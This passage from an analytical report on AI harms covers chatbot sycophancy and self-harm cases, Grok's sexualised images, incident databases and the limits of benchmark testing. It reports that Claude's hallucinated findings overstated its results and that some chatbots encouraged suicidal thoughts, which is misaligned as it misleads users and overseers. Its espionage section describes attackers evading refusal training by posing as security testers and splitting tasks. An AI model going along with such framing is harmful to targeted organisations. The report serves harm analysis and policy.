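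These rules seem useful but limited. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, sycophantic advice had much the same effect whether people believed it came from a human or an AI, so disclosure may do little. If OpenAI's count of referrals is right, referrals alone were not enough for Adam Raine. Three of the five people whose deaths feature in the first eight coordinated cases were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, so the extra protection for minors would not have covered them (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI added parental controls and alerts for parents when ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in distress (reported by Metz for Bloomberg), but these do not help adults either.

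SB 243's main duties don't change what developers train their models to maximise. Developers can change this themselves, as OpenAI did by withdrawing the update, but they need new tests to tell whether the change has worked. Personal advice can't be checked against a list of correct answers, and a short test may miss what happens in a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as conversations grew longer.

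This harm is only partly specific to large language models. Its cause is common to machine learning, because recommenders and chatbots both learn from a target that can diverge from the user's interests. The way the harm happens is new and depends on fluent, open-ended conversation. Changing the target and assessing the risks can help with both kinds of system, but a chatbot's crisis procedures have to work in conversations that nobody can script in advance. Human review would have stopped the fake court citations with little effort, but here it would be a serious intrusion, because someone would have to read people's most private conversations.

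## Deliberate misuse: sexualised images and hacking

Few of the people in the cases so far meant to hurt anyone, but people also use generative AI to do harm on purpose. In those cases the system works as its user intends. In two of the best-documented examples, users of the social network X made sexualised pictures of women and children with the chatbot Grok, and hackers used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code for espionage, though only the espionage depended on a language model.

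### The Grok images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns both X and the chatbot Grok. Grok has a public account on X, where users could ask it to alter photographs. In late December 2025 they began asking it to undress real women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Requests rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

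Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) and TechSpot published figures from Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images, and AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a similar number of images.

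| Who counted | What they counted | Share of images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | Suggestive or undressed images, over 24 hours | 85% | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women, over nine days | At least 41% | About 8,300 |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear, over 11 days | 65% | About 11,400 |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% | Not given |

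The groups used different definitions and dates, so the figures are hard to compare. LexisNexis points out that CCDH did not say how many of the people pictured had consented. Some users, like Musk, were altering pictures of themselves. Even so, all three hourly figures are in the thousands.

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 in all. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds uncertainty.

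The victims included actresses, musicians, influencers and ordinary users of X. One woman demanded the removal of the image of her and wrote that she had never given permission. The news site Indicator reports that Grok added a bikini to an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis.

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and that the British government planned to bring into force a law against creating such images. Countries including Britain, France, India, Australia and Brazil opened investigations. On 8 January X restricted image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later it stopped the Grok account from showing real people in revealing clothes. Neither restriction covered private use of Grok's own app and website. *Grok Continues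 Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that sexualised deepfakes were still on the platform in June.

### What the chatbot added

The pictures came from Aurora, an image generator that xAI had paired with Grok, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Grok usually refused to show people naked but would put them in revealing clothes.

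Grok needed an image generator to make the pictures, because otherwise it could only have described the women in words. People could also have made the pictures without Grok. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note that abusers have long used Photoshop for this, and describe a bot on the messaging app Telegram that used older machine learning methods to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. At the rate Oh measured, Grok made that many in 15 hours.

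Grok made the abuse easier. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" as a typical request, so users needed neither skill nor special software. Grok also posted the results publicly, on a network that the victim and her friends might use. By contrast, people had to seek out Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest specialist forums, which held 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The totals don't measure the relative damage, since a sexual video may well do more harm than a bikini picture.

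None of these additions required fluent conversation. An "undress" button on X would probably have had much the same effect. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of AI-generated sexual images on the network goes much further than Grok.

X said that anyone who asked Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That is reasonable but incomplete. A person who uploads a picture has usually made or found it elsewhere, but here xAI's software both made the picture and published it, so the company could have stopped it at either point. In *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, Fedorczyk argues that developers must build in such safeguards from the start.

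### Espionage with Claude Code

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations.

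Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the main steps and decided what to steal. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got round this by posing as security professionals testing a client's defences, and by dividing the campaign into tasks that looked harmless separately. Claude also tended to invent things. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results, as a lawyer has to check citations.

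Some security experts doubted that the campaign was as automated as Anthropic said, and complained that the company had published no technical evidence for others to check. The report also doesn't explain how Anthropic measured tactical work, and 90 per cent of the actions may require much less than 90 per cent of the skill. The attackers relied mostly on standard, freely available security tools, which supports the critics' view that the methods were not new. But these tools are more dangerous when software can operate them for hours without a skilled operator.

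Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides further evidence, including technical traces from several operations. It reports that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. A French-speaking activist working alone took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

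The clearest official evidence of newer models' hacking ability came in December 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network's designers had not deliberately planted a way in. The two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

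The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A member of the public using the ordinary product would find it much harder to attack a well-defended company. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

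### Marginal risk

Criminals broke into computers and abusers faked nude photographs long before generative AI. A count of attacks that involved AI therefore cannot show how much harm AI added. Kapoor and colleagues try to isolate that addition, the marginal risk. In simplified form:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm with existing tools

To estimate how much harm a model adds, an analyst takes six steps: describe the attacker and the method, establish how much harm people could already do, identify existing defences, gather evidence of what the model adds, assess how easily the defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They were writing about open models, which anyone can download, but the same steps work for a model that a company runs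 itself.

They already considered the marginal risk substantial for sexualised images in 2024. People could adapt an open image generator to depict a particular woman, and anyone who obtained the adapted version could use it more easily than Photoshop. Grok probably added little to what a determined abuser could make. Its much larger effect was to attract people who would never have looked for a specialist tool and give them an audience.

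The answer for hacking has changed since 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first, and the researchers knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model this way. They said their judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically.

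The 2026 evidence makes a low estimate hard to defend for hacking as a whole. The models mainly add labour, which lets a state that already employs many hackers work faster and may let a lone activist run a campaign that would otherwise have been impossible. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, where the most dangerous users stood out by how they organised the AI's work rather than by their technical skill. Defenders gain labour too, so the net effect is uncertain, but it is probably worst for organisations that are slow to fix known flaws.

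Scam messages show how much the answer can depend on existing defences. A simple model is:

victims = messages sent × share that pass the filters × share of recipients who pay

Suppose a scammer sends 100,000 emails, filters let 1 per cent through, and 1 per cent of the people who receive one pay. The scam has 10 victims. If an LLM writes a more convincing email and 2 per cent pay, it has 20. The filters still stop 99,000 emails because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, they can catch a scam email whether a person or a machine wrote it. But if the LLM also words every email differently and 3 per cent get through, the scam has 60 victims.

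Email filters don't protect against scams that take place outside email. Anthropic's 2026 cases include a network of fake dating apps, where a scammer has to keep each victim talking. An LLM could save a lot of labour because it can hold many conversations at once.

Other scams depend on a faked face or voice. Atherton lists the case of an Ohio man who reportedly authorised $20,000 in charges after seeing a deepfake video of Elton John. The scammer could have written the script by hand, but would have struggled to imitate the singer without generated media.

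### When a predictive system helps a misuser

A sepsis alarm or a credit score is of little use to someone who wants to hurt people. Each does only one job, and people can misuse a single-purpose system only if its job is useful for doing harm.

Facial recognition can be misused in this way because it can identify people who may not want to be identified. Atherton's list includes a case in which a US Border Patrol agent allegedly said that facial recognition had identified a person observing immigration officers in Minneapolis. Three days later, the observer reportedly lost membership of a government scheme for faster border checks. Other entries concern gambling companies that allegedly used automated profiling to exploit vulnerable customers.

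More accurate face recognition can make such misuse worse. The Tennessee woman spent months in jail because the software reportedly matched the wrong face, but an observer whom officials want to intimidate is worse off if the match is correct. Comparing error rates between groups will not protect that observer, but rules on who may search for a face, and for what purpose, might.

LLMs can also help with surveillance. Anthropic found people using Claude in systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. An LLM can be misused for any task that the user can describe and the developer fails to block, whereas facial recognition offers only one ability.

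### Why synthetic media need a separate class

In deliberate misuse, the system may not have made an error, so the question about cause needs some adjustment. The cause is a person who wants to do harm and has a tool that can help, which is equally true when facial recognition is misused. The way the harm was done in the Claude Code campaign is new, because the attackers depended on an open-ended model that could carry out many different tasks. Scams that rely on fluent text also do harm in a new way.

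Companies can still use old remedies, such as repairing software flaws, limiting access to their networks and filtering email. The new remedies are training a model to refuse and watching for suspicious accounts, but a genuine security tester may ask for exactly what an attacker wants. The new remedies also do little about open models, whose users can remove the safeguards. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber ability. It has since found a smaller gap, though that comparison did not cover the latest jumps in ability. Hacking and text scams with an LLM are therefore mixed harms.

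The same reasoning would also classify the Grok images as mixed, but that label would suggest that a language model was essential to the harm. A developer could make Grok's text safe and leave the image generator as dangerous as before. The useful remedies restrict the generator, as the EU's ban on such image tools does, or limit the spread of the pictures. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, warned platforms that within weeks they would need ways to limit the spread of deepfakes and illegal intimate images. The non-profit Stop NCII already coordinates the removal of known images across platforms, but it cannot do this for images that nobody has reported.

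Synthetic-media harms also differ in how much a label helps. A "made with AI" label might have saved the Ohio man his money, but it would do little for a woman in a sexualised picture, who can suffer even if everyone knows it is fake. Blocking the generator would help both, and xAI could do that because it ran Aurora itself, but nobody can block the many open image generators that people already run on their own phones and laptops.

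## What the incident databases show

Cases such as the Grok images show how a harm happens but not how common it is. Researchers looking for numbers mostly use public collections of incident reports. The AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC Repository rely on people to submit and review entries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a third collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor's data come from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

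Incident databases mix every kind of AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, found that typical incidents range from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams. One of the database's classification schemes records the technology behind an incident, but it covers only some of the entries. Such schemes also go out of date. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that one that predates the transformer would now put most incidents under "other".

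### 499 incidents involving generative AI

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) went through the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository by hand and picked out 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two of the researchers recorded what kind of output the system produced, who was harmed and how, and what had gone wrong. They practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and settled every disagreement by discussion.

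Fewer than half of the incidents came from systems that produced only text:

| Output | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text (including code) | 219 | 44% |
| Images | 93 | 19% |
| Video | 76 | 15% |
| Audio | 49 | 10% |
| More than one kind | 62 | 12% |

The researchers found malicious use in 198 incidents, more than any other problem, and hallucination in only 56. They found problems with how developers had collected or used data in 86 incidents, and undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI, such as a publisher putting AI art on a book cover, in 80. One incident could count under several headings. A fake court citation, for example, usually counted both as a hallucination and as improper use, because the lawyer should have checked it.

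Malicious use was the leading problem for every kind of output except text, where hallucination was prevalent. Most of the malicious cases involved deepfakes, which people used to impersonate executives, invent political events, sell fake investments or make pornography of people without their consent. These figures support treating synthetic media separately from language models, because the combined total can make generative AI look like mainly a tool for criminals, which describes media generators much better than chatbots.

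Most of the victims, such as women depicted in deepfakes and editors who received large numbers of machine-written stories, had not used the system that harmed them. Among those who had, hallucination was the most common cause of harm.

The totals include some harm that may not have happened. When a report omitted the outcome of an incident, the researchers assumed the worst plausible one. In one such incident, a chatbot convinced its user to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded it as though the advice had been wrong.

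### Technology or method?

An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues (2024), which used LLMs to classify reports of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, reached the opposite conclusions about victims and malice. Li and colleagues summarise it as finding that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person dealing directly with the system, and that most of the harm was not malicious. They attribute the contrast to a difference between generative and traditional AI.

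The technology probably does explain much of the difference in malicious use, because few predictive systems are much use to criminals. The incidents Li and colleagues studied also differ by type of output, even though the same two people coded all of them by the same rules.

The difference in who was harmed is harder to attribute to technology. Li and colleagues counted people as interacting with a system only if they did so "directly and intentionally". By that rule, the Dutch parents accused of fraud, the patients passed over because of the hospital score and the defendants scored by COMPAS were all outsiders. A collection with many such cases should also show mostly outsiders. Velázquez and colleagues may have found the reverse because they treated being assessed by a system as interacting with it. Their collection may also have contained many drivers and other real users.

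A newer study gives some support to this suspicion. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and AI of any kind, again by hand. They found that harm frequently reached children who had never used the system. At a school near Baltimore, for example, a predictive system for detecting weapons mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. But many incidents involving children are deepfakes of classmates, so this collection is not a fair sample of older AI either.

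Using an LLM to classify the reports probably matters less than the definitions. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight LLMs classified the same ten incidents. The experts' agreement with each other on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Several LLMs matched the experts' final joint verdict at least as well as the experts had matched each other. But ten incidents is a tiny sample, and these models are newer than any available for a study published in 2024.

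It also seems harder to classify who was harmed than what the harm was. In *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), two LLMs coded incidents using the same written rules. Their agreement, on a similar scale, was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but 0.76 to 0.83 for who was harmed.

The same people would have to code predictive and generative incidents by the same rules to settle the matter. Li and colleagues have published their coded data, so half the work is done. Until someone does the other half, only the difference in malice seems fairly reliable, not the difference in victims.

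### More reports, of different things

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The yearly total had stayed below 100 until 2022. These totals are not final, because the database's editors keep adding incidents to past years. The OECD's automated monitor has broader coverage and found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

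The types of incidents reported have changed, as well as the total. Booth reports that autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems cited most often before 2023. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. Reports of malicious AI use have grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025.

These figures do not show that facial recognition or risk scores have become safer. Deepfake incidents could outnumber incidents involving those systems even if wrongful arrests had not fallen. Reports of discrimination might have fallen because the systems improved, but they might equally have fallen because journalists now cover chatbots instead. The type of system is also often uncertain. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, partly because a news story about a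 scam advertisement will name the social network that carried it but not the tool that made it.

### Sorting 109 recent entries

The AI Incident Database added 109 entries between February and April 2026. Atherton, one of its editors, grouped them by type of harm, which allows only a rough count by type of system. Scams, political fakes and sexual images account for 49 entries, which mostly involve synthetic media. Faulty documents, chatbot conversations and failures of AI agents account for 26, counted here as language model incidents. Public-sector decisions, physical machines and gambling account for 17, counted here as incidents of predictive systems and physical control. The other 17, on privacy, identity and cybersecurity, could involve almost any type of system.

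Reading the titles one by one changes the result:

| Kind of system | Sorted by harm group | Sorted by title |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | 49 | 55 |
| Language models | 26 | 34 |
| Predictive systems and physical control | 17 | 11 |
| Ordinary software or human handling | Not separated | 5 |
| Unclear | 17 | 4 |

The predictive group shrinks most. Its public-sector entries include language-model errors. Police in England reportedly relied on false intelligence from Microsoft's Copilot when they considered banning visiting football fans, and two organisations reportedly acted on ChatGPT's output. Its physical entries include two whose titles give no sign of machine learning. In one, a navigation system reportedly sent a double-decker bus to a low bridge, injuring seven people. In the other, a delivery van followed its GPS onto tidal mudflats.

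Most of the unclear entries are easy to place. A cloned voice belongs with synthetic media, and a Claude jailbreak that helped someone steal government data belongs with language models. A bug that exposed the cameras of nearly 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners was an ordinary security fault. Two entries in the faulty-documents group also belong elsewhere, because they concern a fabricated screenshot and a deepfake video.

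Four entries remain doubtful. One is a Korean broadcaster's automatic subtitles, which put profanity into a live programme about a Moon mission. The system may have been an LLM or a single-purpose translator like the one Facebook used in 2017. Another reader would probably put several more entries in different groups, since a title gives little evidence of how a system worked. But synthetic media would still be the largest group, well ahead of predictive systems, unless that reader moved a large number of entries.

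A harm can involve a language model without being specific to language models. The 34 language-model entries include fake citations and deleted files, which are both only partly specific to LLMs. None of the 109 titles clearly describes a prompt injection, the harm with the strongest case for being specific to LLMs.

The size of the groups partly reflects where the editor looked. Atherton had been searching news from south-eastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. Nine of the 22 scam entries come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and seven of those nine date from 2023 or 2024. Without entries from these countries, scams and political fakes would tie at 13 each. The search made the database less dependent on English-language news, but it also means that the 109 entries are not a reliable record of what happened in those three months. One of them, a gambling case,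 dates from 2017.

### Which harms get into a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six hurdles between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The chances of clearing each hurdle multiply, so small differences at each one become a large difference in how likely a harm is to be recorded.

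Suppose a shocking chatbot reply has a 90 per cent chance of clearing each hurdle, and a biased credit decision has a 40 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is instructive:

chatbot reply: 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

credit decision: 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.004

The database would include 53 of 100 harmful chatbot replies, but only about 41 of 10,000 biased decisions by a credit model. The chatbot would then look like the bigger problem, although the credit model had done harm 100 times as often.

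Harm from biased scores is less likely to be recorded because it is hard to detect, whereas a chatbot's victim often has a screenshot. Researchers found the bias in the hospital software only because they obtained the patients' records. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. The harm is spread thinly across applicants, none of whom can afford to sue alone, and the lender may replace the model before anyone describes the pattern.

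Databases also tend to miss harms that build up over months or years. Li and colleagues note that both of their sources define an incident as a single event. This affects LLMs as well as older systems. Someone who slowly loses the habit of thinking for themselves will not appear as an incident, and neither will a student or employee who hides their use of a chatbot.

Entries also differ widely in how much harm they represent. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the AI Incident Database in counting an ongoing episode as one incident. By that rule, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, with nearly 35,000 wrongly accused parents, counts the same as one Bulgarian advertisement that used an actor's face to sell a joint-pain product. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeated failures among the field's unsolved problems. This problem matters particularly for widely used models, because the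 same fault can harm thousands of people in separate conversations.

Companies know more about their own systems than journalists do and could fill some of these gaps, but they rarely volunteer the information. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three big collections into 9,001 incidents and compared them with the filings in which companies must describe to the American financial regulator the risks that matter to investors. The companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, the company had never mentioned that type of risk.

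In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, and Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk before or afterwards. This is only one pair of cases, and the filings cover risks that might cost investors money, whatever kind of model is involved, but here they left out the harm from the older technology.

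### Counting conversations as well as harms

More use can produce more incidents even if the technology is getting safer. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count runs together:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Recorded incidents rose by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Nobody has a figure for the use of all AI, but if use had, for example, doubled over the same period and the share of harms recorded had stayed the same, harms per use would have fallen by about 22 per cent (1.55 / 2 ≈ 0.78). If journalists had also become more attentive, the fall would have been larger.

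The researchers tried the method on chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They asked how many conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm included a reply that encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They counted each such conversation as one harm, whether or not the person was harmed afterwards.

The incident databases were almost useless for this purpose. A search of the OECD's monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries described whole groups of users or chatbots instead of individual events.

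They therefore based their estimate on other figures, mainly from OpenAI. They took the company's worldwide number of weekly users, assumed that 18 per cent were American, and scaled the result up to cover other chatbots using shares of web traffic. That gave about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of suicidal intent, which gives about 365,000 people a week for December 2025.

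To estimate how many of those conversations went badly, they used OpenAI's tests of successive ChatGPT models:

| Period | Assumed share of conversations with an undesirable reply |
|---|---|
| January 2024 to July 2025 | 60% |
| August and September 2025 | 20% |
| October to December 2025 | 8% |

Adding up the months gave these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
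| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, but the risk in each conversation fell to a little over half its earlier level:

1.67 / 3 ≈ 0.56

The paper prints this fraction inverted, as 3/1.7 = 0.55. Three divided by 1.7 is about 1.8, which would mean chatbots had become more dangerous. The error is only in the printed fraction, and the paper's conclusion is correct for its figures.

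The estimate depends on several assumptions that could easily be wrong. One is that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT and has the same kind of users, although companion apps attract more teenagers and tend to agree with them more. Another is that OpenAI's October 2025 figure of 0.15 per cent also held throughout 2024. The estimate includes no test results for models older than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests used "challenging" conversations, so 60 per cent is probably too high for ordinary ones.

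The number of users may also be too high. The same assumptions imply roughly 117 million weekly American users of ChatGPT in August 2025, while the families suing OpenAI put the figure at 67.7 million. Such an error would inflate the table's figures in millions for both years, so it would not necessarily affect the trend. Mengesha and colleagues make this point about steady biases in general, and it is the best reason to trust the 0.56 more than the 4 million.

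Even the trend is uncertain. If chatbots had been as risky in 2025 as in 2024, there would have been 7.2 million harmful conversations in 2025, or 60 per cent of 12 million. The researchers allow for their harm estimates being wrong by a factor of two, so the true figure could be as high as 8 million. In simulations with that much uncertainty, 58.6 per cent of the results showed use rising and risk per conversation falling, 9.8 per cent showed both rising, and the remaining 31.6 per cent were too close to classify.

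These figures are consistent with both a company's claim that its chatbot has become safer and a support group's report that it sees more people in trouble. The count also leaves out people whom a chatbot helped. A full account would subtract any harm that the chatbot prevented, which these data cannot measure.

The method is less useful for comparing LLMs with other kinds of AI. Vehicle makers file crash reports, but for most systems nobody outside the company knows how many decisions or conversations there have been. For deliberate harm, even the company may not know the number of attempts, because attackers hide their activity and few people report a failed scam. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine the trends in deepfake scams and cyberattacks, but had to leave both unclassified. Deepfake scams were the largest group among the 109 new entries, but nobody can yet say whether the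 risk from them is rising or falling.

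## Safeguards that carry over and safeguards that do not

Engineers developed most safeguards against AI harms for one kind of system. Accuracy tests on held-back cases come from predictive systems, and refusal training comes from chatbots. Organisations rely on human review for both kinds of system.

### What a held-back test can promise

Suppose a lender tests a credit model on n past cases, chosen at random from the same population as its future applicants. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that the error rate in the test is off by more than ε:

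P(|test error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 1,000 cases and ε = 0.05, the limit is 2e^(−5), or about 1.3 per cent, so the lender can be almost certain that the test is right to within 5 percentage points. This guarantee covers only the label the model predicts, which is why the hospital score passed its test. It also no longer holds if the cases change, as they did in Amsterdam, but the lender at least knows what task the model will perform.

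The developer of an LLM does not. Suppose a test covers a tenth of what people do with the model and finds errors in 5 per cent of those cases. The error rate across all uses is:

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × (error rate in untested uses)

This could be anywhere from 0.5 to 90.5 per cent. More questions of the same kind would make the 5 per cent figure more precise but would hardly narrow the range. The extremes are unlikely, because models that do well at one task often do well at others, but the test does not rule them out.

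Many questions about an LLM also have no agreed answer to test against. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the example of measuring how often a chatbot demeans people. Someone must first decide which groups to consider, which phrases count and who should judge them. A list of demeaning phrases might include comparisons to animals but leave out calling disabled people "inspirational", which some of them find demeaning. The researchers argue that checking results against labelled data tests only one narrow kind of validity, because the labels already depend on such decisions.

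Existing tests often don't reflect real use. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks, or standard tests, published between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Newer benchmarks may be better. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) adds that tests often ignore how much a model's answers vary and mark them only as right or wrong, so a trivial mistake counts the same as a disastrous one.

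The held-back questions may not even be new to the model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares some models to a student who has received the complete set of exam questions in advance. If a model has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of the questions and can answer 60 per cent of the others, its score will be:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72

A lender can keep test cases out of its model's training data by storing them in a separate file. But an LLM's developer has to search an enormous body of training text for copies, paraphrases and online discussions of the test questions, or write new questions and keep them secret.

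### When people use the model

Even an accurate test of a model can be a poor guide to what happens when people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs or whatever they would normally use at home.

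| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with LLMs chose the right action about as often as people without them, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to the model. One got the correct advice, to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

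The models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these results. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while people using it scored below 20 per cent. Simulated patients scored better than the human participants, and their scores only weakly predicted how real people did. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a developer could not tell that from exam scores.

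Simulations can still expose problems that their designers think to include. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, ordinary simulated conversations changed the accuracy of six LLMs by at most 6 percentage points, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient held biased views. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) found a similar gap between test scores and usefulness in 28 documented cases from education, healthcare and software engineering, though they do not show how common the gap is.

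Testing on held-out data carries over best when an LLM has one fixed task. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tests leading LLMs and clinical decision software on sorting patients' messages by urgency. Doctors can label past messages for such a test, and the result should hold as long as the model, the prompt and the kind of patient stay the same.

### Refusals and filters cannot fix a bad target

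Refusal training deals with requests a model should not carry out, and an output filter blocks answers nobody should receive. A scoring system with a badly chosen target may have neither problem. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the example of Starbucks's staff-scheduling software. The software saved money by matching shifts to predicted customer numbers, but workers got their schedules at short notice and their hours varied greatly from week to week.

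As with the hospital score, the request was ordinary and no single shift was forbidden. Starbucks could have added a filter to reject late changes, but only after recognising that predictable hours mattered, and then it could have made them part of the target instead. Passing uncertain cases to a person would not have helped either, because the software could predict customer numbers with complete confidence and still produce a bad schedule.

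Hoffmann uses the term "integration harm" for harm from a system that works as intended in an unsuitable setting. In Chicago, a gunshot detection system sent police out about 70 times a day. Officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls and were less likely to make an arrest. A better safeguard is to assess such a system's effects before installing it, with help from the people it will affect.

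Appeals can catch errors that the assessment misses. In Arkansas, an algorithm miscalculated home care hours for more than 19 per cent of the disabled people in a state programme. Neither the agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

### People overseeing scores

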